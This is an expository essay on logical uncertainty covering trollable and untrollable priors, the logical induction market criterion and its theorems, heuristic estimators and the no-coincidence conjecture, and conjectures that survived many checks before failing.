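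*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* explains what probably goes wrong, using a sequence that behaves like flips of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. The prior discards any program that makes a wrong prediction. Among programs that predict every flip, those still correct after 1,000 flips hold only about 2^−881 of the group's original weight. A program that predicts nothing until flip 1,000 avoids these early mistakes. Its code must specify the number 1,000, which takes perhaps 20 extra bits and so multiplies its weight by 2^−20. These untested programs therefore dominate the prediction, and the prior fails to learn the 30% frequency. The argument is only a proof sketch because it does not cover programs that predict some of the flips, but it seems hard to see how those would fix the problem.

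### How true theorems can mislead a computable prior

Conditioning on a theorem changes a prior only if the theorem starts with a probability below 1, so the prior must meet weaker logical requirements. A common choice is to require coherence only for propositional logic. The prior must then follow the truth tables for "and", "or", "not" and "implies", but it can ignore the internal structure of a sentence that begins "for every number". A program can check truth tables, so such a prior can be computable, and a theorem of PA can have a probability below 1 until somebody proves it. This is close to what Hacking and Garber wanted.

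Anyone who chooses the order of the proofs can push such a prior almost anywhere. The essay *All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes a troll who tells a mathematician only true theorems. It credits this version of the proof mainly to Garrabrant. Let P be the mathematician's prior. Assume that a program can compute P's values exactly, and that P gives every theorem a probability above 0. Let F be a sentence that is still open, with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

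**There is a theorem B with P(B given F) of at most 1/2.** Suppose instead that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given F. Then every sentence that PA refutes would have a probability below 1/2 given F, because its negation is a theorem. A program could therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing P(sentence given F) and checking whether it exceeds 1/2. No program can do that, so B must exist. The troll can find B by listing theorems and computing this probability for each.

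**Learning "F implies B" at least halves the odds of F.** This statement is a theorem, because B is one and anything implies a true statement. By truth tables, "F and (F implies B)" is equivalent to "F and B", while "not F and (F implies B)" is equivalent to "not F". The new odds of F are therefore

P(F and B) / P(not F) = P(B given F) × P(F) / P(not F),

which is at most half the old odds.

**The troll can repeat the trick.** The mathematician's revised probabilities are still computable and still obey propositional logic, so another theorem exists that halves the odds of F again. If F starts at even odds, ten rounds bring it to 1 to 1,024 or less, a probability below 0.1%. F may still be true, and may even be a theorem whose proof the mathematician has not seen. The troll can also use the trick on "not F", which doubles the odds of F each time, so about twenty more rounds could bring them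 to 1,024 to 1 in favour. If nobody ever proves or refutes F, the troll can keep moving its probability up and down forever.

Each update looks reasonable by itself. The Banach–Tarski theorem says that, given the axiom of choice, one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls the same size as the first. Many people who learn this become a little less sure of the axiom. The trouble comes from what the troll leaves out. Suppose F and B are independent and each has probability 1/2, so each of the four combinations of true and false has probability 1/4. Learning that F implies B eliminates the case where F is true and B is false, and the probability of F drops to 1/3. If the troll then admitted that B is true, that would eliminate the case where both are false, and the probability of F would return to 1/2. But the troll moves on to the next misleading implication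 without mentioning that B is true.

Any mathematician or theorem-proving program has to search for proofs in some order, and the main worry in the essay is that a reasoner could mislead itself, even without an enemy, by searching in an unlucky order. A proof of F would eventually correct the mistake, but Emmy, the embedded agent from the previous section, often has to act before any proof arrives. The essay also proves a similar result for certain priors that condition on "B is provable" instead of on B.

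### Eisenstat's untrollable mathematician

A remark reported in the same essay suggests that the trolled mathematician should also consider how the theorems are chosen. Someone who sees only blue balls come out of a ball pit should draw one conclusion if the balls are picked at random and another if somebody is choosing which to show. The mathematician takes in each theorem but ignores the fact that this one arrived rather than another true one.

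Sam Eisenstat found a prior that uses this information, and *An Untrollable Mathematician* described it in January 2018. The sampling process is Demski's, except that it checks only for propositional contradictions. Eisenstat read the random sequence as the order in which mathematical truths are announced. After seeing a proof of B, the mathematician conditions on "B was the next sentence announced", which is more specific than "B is true".

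Let μ(F) be the chance of drawing F in any one round, before discarding anything. As long as the announcements have not settled F, it could be the next sentence, so its probability is at least μ(F). "Not F" could also come next, so the probability of F is at most 1 − μ(not F). If both chances are 1%, the probability of F must stay between 1% and 99%, whatever order the theorems arrive in. Starting from even odds, the troll could halve the odds at most six times, to 1 to 64, because a seventh halving would take the probability below 1%.

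Ordinary conditioning on "F implies B" throws out every future containing F and "not B", so F permanently loses the probability those futures carried. But in Eisenstat's version, the process continues from the point where "F implies B" is announced. F is still as likely as before to be drawn next, and if it is drawn, the process will reject "not B" later.

The probabilities also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever settles. Some finite set of sentences containing F and its negation is large enough that the process will almost certainly draw one of those two before it draws anything outside the set. The members of this set have only finitely many logical relations among them, so the announcements eventually stop revealing new ones. Later theorems can affect F's probability only through sentences outside the set, which hardly matter. The final probabilities depend on which sentences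 are eventually announced, not on their order. If these include every theorem of PA, the limit is a coherent prior over the complete extensions of PA, which is where this approach began.

So an ordinary prior can learn from proofs and still limit how far a troll can move its probabilities by choosing the order of the proofs. But the chances μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more, and for nearly every sentence the limits are so close to 0 and 1 that they hardly restrict the troll. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a cartoon explanation of the result, objected that this is especially awkward in arithmetic, where infinite families of sentences seem essentially alike but only finitely many members can have meaningful limits.

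The prior also treats every announcement as a draw from one fixed distribution. After a thousand one-sided theorems from a troll, it still expects the next sentence to come from the usual mixture, so it cannot learn that its model of where theorems come from is wrong. Another commenter called this way of avoiding trolls "a bit cheaty". Because the prior draws sentences much as Demski's did, Hahn's example should apply to it too: told that 90% of a long list of unrelated statements are true, it would still give the simplest ones a probability of about 0.5.

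Resisting trolling and making good statistical guesses are therefore separate properties, and none of these priors has both. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents logical induction, which has both but does not treat learning a theorem as conditioning on it.

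## How does logical induction assign probabilities ahead of proof?

Logical induction replaces conditioning with a market. One program sets a price for every mathematical statement so that no other program betting against those prices can make unlimited profits. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) gave an algorithm that does this and showed that many of the properties people had wanted from a reasoner with limited time follow from it.

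Under the betting argument for coherence, accepting any bet that is certain to lose counts against a reasoner, even if nobody could tell that it was. Logical induction relaxes this standard so that a losing bet counts only if a reasonably fast program could have found it.

### Prices, traders and plausible worlds

The theorems come from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite list Dₙ of sentences on each day n, including every sentence from earlier days. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Each day, the reasoner also posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. The reasoner has to buy or sell shares at the posted price.

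A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. It can run for longer on later days, but its running time on day n may grow only as a polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices so far, including today's, into an order to buy or sell particular shares. The formula has to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the prices never causes a jump in the order.

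Self-reference is the reason for this rule. Gödel's technique gives a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. It would profit at any price, because the sentence is true whenever it buys and false whenever it sells. But if a continuous strategy buys at low prices and sells at high ones, there must be a price at which it does neither.

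The market also needs a way to value a share before anyone knows whether the sentence is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that paying out only when a proof appears would make it a market in provability. If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, shares in the sentence and in its negation would both be worthless, so their prices need not add up to $1.

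Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value shares in every plausible world. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, following the truth tables for "and", "or", "not" and "implies". It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true. Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. In one of them, the googol-th digit of pi might be both 3 and 7, as long as the deductive process has not yet ruled this out.

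When shares are valued this way, a trader can profit from inconsistent prices even among sentences that will never be proved or disproved. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears in Dₙ, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

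Now let Hₙ be a trader's total holdings of cash and shares after day n, and let W(Hₙ) be their value in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(Hₙ) : n is any day, and W is plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not above. In other words, the trader risks only a fixed amount but could gain more than any amount you name. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Traders may still make money, as long as there is a ceiling on what each of them can make.

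### How the algorithm finds its prices

The algorithm has to hold off infinitely many traders at once, and it does this by merging them into a single one.

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and cuts the program off if it runs for longer than the polynomial allows. Every permitted trader appears somewhere on this list. On day n, only the first n of them trade.
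2. **Give them budgets.** For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy that can lose at most b dollars. The copy trades as the original does, but the algorithm shrinks any order that could take its losses past b dollars in some plausible world.
3. **Combine the copies.** The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can therefore lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2.
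4. **Set the prices.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing in any world.

If some trader could exploit the market, then the combined trader could too. The exploiter's losses are limited, so one of its copies has a budget large enough that its trades never need to be scaled down. The combined trader receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and loses at most $2 in total on the other copies and traders. So it is enough to set prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

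We can find such prices with a rule that adds to each sentence's current price the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Only finitely many sentences are involved on a given day, so a list of prices is a point in a finite-dimensional cube, and the rule maps that cube to itself. The rule is continuous because the strategies are, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, the combined trader buys shares of a sentence only if the price is already $1 and sells them only if the price is already $0, and neither trade can make money in any world.

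The algorithm finds an approximate solution by searching through lists of fractions for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The gains over all days then add up to at most $1, so the combined trader cannot exploit the market, and neither can any other trader.

Prices reflect the estimates of several traders. Suppose that, at a price of x dollars, one trader orders 0.2 − x shares of a sentence and another orders 3 × (0.6 − x), where a negative order is a sale. The total order is 2 − 4x, which is zero at a price of 50 cents. This price is a weighted average of 20 and 60 cents, the prices at which the first and second traders would stop trading, with three times as much weight on the second. At 50 cents, the first trader sells 0.3 shares to the second. If the sentence is true, the second trader gains 15 cents and the first loses 15 cents. A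 trader that keeps losing eventually uses up its budget and no longer affects the price.

### A trader who bets on the digits of pi

Suppose that on day n the reasoner has to assign a probability to the sentence "a certain decimal digit of pi is a 7", and that the digit's position grows very quickly with n. Garrabrant and colleagues choose the position with the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height. Each sentence is then easy to write down, but deduction settles it only long after day n.

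Their proof that the price should approach 10 cents uses a trader like this one, which buys nothing at 8 cents or more, a full share at 6 cents or less, and a proportional fraction in between, such as half a share at 7 cents. Its holdings in digits that are still unsettled never total more than one share. The table shows five days of its trading at invented prices. Assuming that deduction settles each digit within a day or two keeps the example short.

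| Day | Price of that day's sentence | Unsettled shares already held | Shares bought | Cash after trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6¢ | 0 | 1 | −6¢ |
| 2 | 5¢ | 1 | 0 | −6¢ |
| 3 | 7¢ | 0 | ½ | −9.5¢ |
| 4 | 6¢ | ½ | ½ | −12.5¢ |
| 5 | 9¢ | 0 | 0 | 37.5¢ |

On day 2 the price is attractive, but the trader already holds one unsettled share and has to wait. Its net worth is −6 cents in some plausible worlds and 94 cents in others. Before day 3, a proof shows that the first digit was a 2, which makes the share worthless. Before day 5, proofs show that day 3's digit was a 7 and day 4's was not, so the half share on day 3's digit pays 50 cents.

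The trader was lucky here, but doesn't need luck in the long run. If the price keeps falling to 6 cents, the trader eventually buys a thousand shares for at most $80 in total. About a hundred of them pay $1 each, for a profit of at least $20, and further purchases raise the profit without limit. This can't happen with a logical inductor, so from some day onwards the price must stay above 6 cents. Moving the thresholds closer to 10 cents gives the same result for any price below 10, and a similar argument, with a trader who sells when the price is too high, applies to prices above 10. The price of the n-th sentence on day n therefore approaches 10 cents, even though each sentence's price later goes to $1 or to zero.

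The limit of one unsettled share matters because the criterion depends on a trader's losses in the worst plausible world. A trader that kept buying while it waited for proofs could accumulate any number of unsettled shares, all worthless in some plausible world, so its possible losses would be unlimited.

The argument also assumes that a tenth of the digits this trader buys are 7s. As in the Benford test, the digits have to appear random under any efficient rule, and here the rule may also use the market's prices.

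### What the criterion guarantees

The other main theorems have similar proofs. Each describes a trader who would exploit any market that lacked the property in question.

**Prices converge.** Suppose the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle and never risking more than the price of one share. Logical induction rules out unlimited profit at bounded risk, so every price must converge, including the prices of sentences that PA never decides. The troll from the previous section could move an ordinary prior up and down forever with well-chosen theorems, but moving these prices the same way would give the trader unlimited profit.

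**The limiting prices are coherent.** If PA proves φ but the price of φ stays at 95 cents, a trader can wait for the proof and then buy a share every day for a sure profit of 5 cents each. When φ and ψ exclude each other, similar trades force the price of "φ or ψ" towards the sum of their prices. By Gaifman's theorem, the limit is a weighting of the complete extensions of PA, as it was for Demski's prior.

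Coherence in the limit alone is not hard to get. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) obtains it from the logician Solomon Feferman's 1960 observation that PA can define a complete and consistent extension of itself. Assigning probability 1 to every sentence in that extension and 0 to every other sentence is coherent, and a program can approximate this assignment with guesses that it revises only finitely often for each sentence. But the assignment gives probability 0 or 1 even to sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove.

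If PA does not refute φ, a logical inductor's limiting price for φ is above zero. Otherwise a trader could exploit the market starting with one dollar. It would spend up to 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, and there would always be a plausible world in which all its shares paid out. The same argument with sales shows that the limiting price is below $1 if PA does not prove φ. So the limiting price of "PA is consistent" is strictly between $0 and $1. Yet the inductor learns to give a probability near 1 to "PA has no contradiction with a proof shorter than f(n) symbols", for any computable function f, however fast it grows.

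A logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Let prg be a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although Peano arithmetic (PA) has no general proof of this. Each case "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem of PA, but its proof may take far longer than n days to appear. The logical inductor's price for the n-th case on day n still approaches $1. If that price kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least 5 cents. The logical induction criterion rules out such repeated profits, however long the proofs take.

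The result holds for any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. Once enough of them had turned out to be true, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before proving it.

Prices also come to reflect relations between sentences ahead of proof. The prices of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" on day n add up to an amount that approaches $1 as n grows, even while nobody knows which of the three is right.

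Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, connects logical induction to models of agents that read each other's source code before they play a game. One such agent cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds no proof within its limits, it has no intermediate degree of confidence to act on. Levine suggests that a logical inductor could supply one by assigning a probability to the sentence "the opponent cooperates" while the agent searches for a proof. The theorems about logical induction would best support this probability when the agent faces a long series of similar opponents, and they give no guarantee for a single encounter.

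**A logical inductor's probabilities are calibrated.** If the inductor gives a probability of about 80% to certain statements in a sequence, and the fraction of those that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. The fraction doesn't always converge. For example, a sequence might consist of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where every sentence in a block is equivalent to the claim that a particular remote digit of pi is even, with a different digit for each block. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should give each sentence 50%. But after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences so far are true, and if the next block is false, nearly all will be false. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the fraction of true sentences returns close to the stated probability infinitely often.

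**The inductor has accurate beliefs about its own prices.** The market is a program, so PA can express claims about its future prices. Take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If the inductor were confident the sentence was true, the price would be high and the sentence false. If it were confident the sentence was false, the price would be low and the sentence true. The price instead approaches 80 cents, and stays so close that no polynomial-time trader can profit by guessing which side it will fall on. For ordinary sentences, the inductor's current probability comes to match its current estimate of its later probability, so it expects no net change.

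This is useful for an embedded agent such as Emmy, but a logical inductor only assigns probabilities, so she still needs a way to choose.

### Guarantees without deadlines

These theorems guarantee nothing about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if you change its prices on any finite number of days. It could, for example, give every sentence probability 0 on day 23, so the criterion doesn't ensure that an agent that has to act that day has sensible probabilities.

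No program can compute a general bound on how long recovery takes. Suppose a program could give, for any sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof of φ. The other tries smaller and smaller ε, looking for a day later than the one the program gives for that ε on which the price is at or below 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ is not a theorem, its price has a limit below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in PA.

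The algorithm is also extremely slow. Each day it tests lists of prices by brute force, and if the traders' orders involve m sentences, checking one list can mean going through 2^m combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weights computable hypotheses by simplicity, as AIXI does. No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, but its idea of combining many predictors is common in machine learning. An agent with a decision to make would usually want the algorithm to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, but has no way to direct it to do so.

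Some of the running time is unavoidable. *Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* proves that, in general, a predictor cannot do as well as every other predictor with the same limit on its running time, even up to a constant factor. For example, an environment can run the predictor and then output whichever bit the predictor gave the lower probability. Another predictor that does the same calculation will get every bit right. So a reasoner that does as well as every polynomial-time predictor will generally need more time than they do.

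Limiting traders to polynomial time affects only how soon a logical inductor learns a pattern. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that a logical inductor viewed only on days 2^(2^n) is a market that even exponential-time traders can't exploit. These days are so far apart that a calculation taking exponential time in n takes polynomial time in the day number.

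The criterion also does not fully determine the probabilities, so two logical inductors for PA can disagree. Their average need not be a logical inductor, and *the set of logical inductors is not convex* gives a counterexample. Let φₙ be the sentence "the first inductor's price for φₙ on day n is below 50 cents". The first inductor's price approaches 50 cents. The second inductor faces more powerful traders, who have time to compute the first one's prices and so know whether φₙ is true. Its price therefore approaches $1 when φₙ is true and $0 when it is false, which puts the average near 75 cents or 25 cents respectively. A trader can then tell from the average price whether φₙ is true and bet accordingly.

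The limiting prices would not satisfy the criterion if a market used them from day 1 and never changed them. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* describes a trader who goes through all the sentences and buys ever larger amounts of the cheaper ones. Given an endless list of yes-or-no questions, adding the less likely answer to the answers so far at least halves the price of the whole combination each time. If the prices never change, all these combinations are true in some plausible world, and the trader's possible gain has no limit. An actual inductor would raise its prices in response to the buying, so the criterion describes a good process of revision rather than a good fixed set of probabilities.

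For decisions, the most important gap concerns conditional probabilities. The inductor's probability for φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. If PA does not refute ψ, these ratios form a logical inductor for PA with ψ as an extra axiom, and all the theorems apply to them. But early prices can be inconsistent, and a small denominator magnifies the errors. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which "φ and ψ" is priced at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, so the ratio is 1,200% and has to be capped at 100%. If PA refutes ψ, the price of ψ goes to zero and nothing guarantees that the ratios stay sensible.

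When an agent asks what would have happened if it had acted differently, what it supposes can be refuted, because its procedure's actual output contradicts the supposition. Until the supposition is refuted, the inductor still has to allow for plausible worlds in which it is true, so the inductor's answers may be reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues could not prove that they are, and a later variant, counterfactual induction, is an attempt to fill this gap.

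### The theorems come from a source that cannot err

Logical induction treats every sentence the deductive process outputs as true. Once a sentence appears in Dₙ, worlds in which it is false are no longer plausible, and no later evidence can make them plausible again. If a faulty process output the false sentence 6288 + 1048 = 7337, the traders would drive its price to $1. If the process later output the negation too, no plausible worlds would remain. Traders' gains are measured in plausible worlds, so no further gains could be measured, no trader would count as exploiting the market, and any prices would satisfy the criterion.

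Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining the deductive process as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. A real database runs on physical hardware, and its users see only what a screen displays, so they have to decide whether to trust the screen before treating what it shows as Dₙ.

Suppose a calculator displays 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048. Putting the equation itself into Dₙ assumes that the calculator is infallible. An alternative is to put in only the observation that the display reads 7336, and let the market assign the equation a probability. Garrabrant and colleagues note that some of the framework's basic sentences could describe bits in a webcam image while others express mathematics, but they leave the details to future work.

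In such a market, a trader could bet on whatever answers the calculator displayed. If the calculator had been right on 99% of the sums that deduction later settled, these bets would tend to push the price of a newly displayed answer towards 99 cents. However, this requires a long series of displayed answers that proofs eventually confirm or refute, and it still treats observations of the display as certain. The price would also depend only on the track record, so a screen that showed answers copied from a book, without doing the sums, would get the same price as a working calculator with the same record.

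## Can anything short of a proof be evidence for a mathematical statement?

A logical inductor learns from their track record which predictions to trust. Mathematicians often have a better guide, a reason to expect a particular answer before anyone has proved it. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Number theorists came to believe without a proof that there are infinitely many, and they could also estimate how many lie below any given bound. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) use this estimate to ask what makes such reasoning good. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment.

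### Counting twin primes without finding any

The estimate relies on the presumption of independence. If you have probabilities for A and for B, and know nothing about how A and B are related, you multiply the probabilities to get one for "A and B". If you later notice a connection, you revise the estimate.

By the prime number theorem, a number picked at random from those up to N = 100,000,000 is prime with probability about 1/ln N, or 1 in 18.4. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 1/ln²N, or about 1 in 339. There would then be roughly 295,000 pairs of primes that differ by 2 in this range.

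But the two events are connected. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. The other primes have a smaller effect in the opposite direction. For 3 to divide neither x nor x + 2, x must leave a remainder of 2 on division by 3. This has probability 1/3, whereas independence would give (2/3)² = 4/9, so the estimate needs a factor of 3/4. For any odd prime p the factor is

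(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

which is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The product of all these factors is the twin prime constant C₂, about 0.660. With the factor of 2 for even numbers, the correction is 2C₂, or about 1.32, and the estimate rises to 389,000.

This estimate is still too low, because 1/ln N is the density of primes near N, and primes are more common among smaller numbers. Adding up 2C₂/ln²x over the whole range, instead of using its value at N throughout, gives 440,368. The true count is 440,312, so the new estimate, which doesn't rely on finding any twin primes, is off by about one part in 8,000.

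Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways an estimate like this can go wrong. One is chance. The simple formula predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and there happen to be four. The other is that someone may notice a new connection. The uncorrected argument predicts as many pairs of primes x and x + 1 as twin primes. Since the expected number of these pairs grows without limit, the argument gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

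The probability the argument gives therefore accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the argument has overlooked something. For some questions, chance accounts for most of the uncertainty. SHA-256, a standard function, scrambles its input into 256 bits, and nobody knows whether any 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. If the outputs behave like independent random strings, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256), or about 63%. The same reasoning gives a probability of 100% that there are infinitely many twin primes, but a sensible person would be slightly less certain because the reasoning may have missed something.

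How much less depends on how often such arguments overlook something, and there are no good figures for this. Christiano and colleagues looked at a sample from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than three quarters of them. This estimate measures how widely the method applies rather than how often it is right.

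### What a heuristic estimator should do

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and reports that the statement is proved, that it is refuted, or that the proof is no good. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for arguments that fall short of proof. Their heuristic estimator takes a quantity X and a list of arguments π₁, ..., πₙ, and quickly returns a best guess

Ẽ(X, π₁, ..., πₙ).

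If X is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the estimator's guess for X is a probability that the statement is true. Unlike a proof checker, the estimator must produce a guess even when it is given no arguments, and it must weigh arguments against each other because they may all be inconclusive.

They list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- **Constants:** the estimate of a fixed number c is c.
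- **Linearity:** the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs:** for any proof that X ≥ 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments are on the list.
- **Irrelevance:** an argument that has nothing to do with X leaves its estimate alone.
- **Order and repetition:** rearranging or repeating the arguments changes nothing.
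- **Independence:** if the arguments give no reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

These properties are surprisingly easy to violate. One example is an estimator that accepts only proofs that a quantity X lies between two bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. But the estimator gives each a value of 1/2, for a total of 2, which violates linearity. Treating A and B as independent would suggest 1/4 for each.

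Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt tracks chosen correlations between the parts of a calculation, but it often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. They state irrelevance and independence only informally, so the question of whether the six properties are compatible is not yet precise.

A seventh property, that a valid argument should never make an estimate worse, does conflict with the others. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimator starts with an estimate of 0 for each, so by linearity it estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate of the sum to 1, because the proof is irrelevant to B and C. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2. An adversary who chooses which valid arguments to present can therefore mislead the estimator, much as the troll misled the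 mathematician.

They therefore aim for a weaker kind of protection. Once the estimator has seen a good argument, such as the corrected one for twin primes, its answer should stay close to the right value even if an adversary supplies every other argument on the list. It is hard to accept the good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. For example, Harald Cramér's model treats the primes as a random set that includes each x with probability 1/ln x, and it misses the 1.32 correction. Letting people prove any property of the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with that property could repair this, but it would also let someone reach any conclusion by picking the property carefully enough.

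A logical inductor does not solve this problem either. The argument above would not make it raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture, although the inductor could learn to rely on such arguments after many of them had predicted well.

### Does every coincidence have a reason?

Mathematicians expect the digits of pi to be evenly distributed, so that 3 makes up 10% of them in the long run. If 3 made up 11%, they would look for an explanation. Timothy Gowers has proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always happens for a reason, even if the reason is not a proof. This would help to justify the presumption of independence, because large departures from independence would leave signs that someone could find.

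In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned the idea into a conjecture about circuits. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of simple operations on bits, and it is reversible if every operation can be undone. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Define P(C) as the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, the verifier, that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

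- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

P is an outrageous coincidence if we model a random reversible circuit as a random shuffling of all strings of 3n bits. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. We should therefore expect about 2^n such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about e^(−2^n). With n = 10, there are about a million such inputs and 1,024 expected outputs, and the chance of getting none is roughly 1 in 10^445.

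Some circuits have the property for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is, in effect, that every circuit with property P has some structure like this, which a short string can identify for the verifier.

The advice does not have to prove that the circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Then only 2^n different inputs matter, each still with a 2^(−n) chance of a hit, so the chance of no hits is about 1/e, or 37%. Since V must accept every circuit that has the property, advice that points out the unchanged bits should be enough to make it accept, even though most circuits of this kind lack the property. The advice raises the probability that the circuit has the property from almost nothing to 37%, which is a good deal of evidence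 but not a proof.

The conjecture is plausible because V is allowed some errors. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. That equality would imply that every logical formula that is never true has a short, easily checked proof that it is never true. But a version that is too lenient becomes trivial. The researchers first considered circuits with a single output bit that is always 1, but a verifier could handle those without any advice by trying a few random inputs.

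The Alignment Research Center cares about the conjecture because it hopes to explain why trained neural networks perform so much better than random ones, which assumes that an explanation exists. Its researchers suspect that the conjecture, if true, is independent of standard set theory, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has property P by chance, and they see no way to do that. If they are right, evidence short of a proof is the best support anyone can have for the conjecture.

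### When billions of confirmations mislead

Checking cases is a more familiar kind of evidence. Let q be the probability that the checks would find no counterexample to a conjecture if it were false. A true conjecture passes every check, so by Bayes' rule an unbroken run of successes multiplies the odds of the conjecture by 1/q. A million successful checks are therefore strong evidence if a false conjecture would probably have failed one of them, and almost no evidence otherwise.

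In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any N above 1, the numbers with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture fails for some N. In 1980 Minoru Tanaka found that it first fails at N = 906,150,257, so anyone checking each N in order would have seen more than 900 million confirmations in a row.

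Franz Mertens's conjecture of 1897 went unrefuted for longer. Let M(n) be a running total that starts at 0 and goes through the numbers from 1 to n. It rises by 1 for a number that is a product of an even number of different primes (including 1, which has none), falls by 1 if the number of primes is odd, and stays the same if any prime factor repeats. Mertens conjectured that M(n) lies between −√n and √n for every n above 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele refuted this in 1985 without producing a counterexample. Later calculations up to 10^16 found none, though Seungki Kim and Phong Nguyen have shown that the first counterexample lies below about e^(1.96 × 10^19).

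The presumption of independence gave better guidance than the checks did. If the steps of M(n) were independent coin flips, the total would eventually pass √n, and any fixed multiple of it. This model is too crude to predict when, since a real series of coin flips would almost certainly have passed √n well before 10^16. But in 1942 A. E. Ingham showed that both conjectures must fail unless there are exact whole-number relations among the heights of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function closely tied to the distribution of primes. Nobody had any reason to expect such relations, so the natural guess, 16 years before Haselgrove's proof, was that both conjectures were false.

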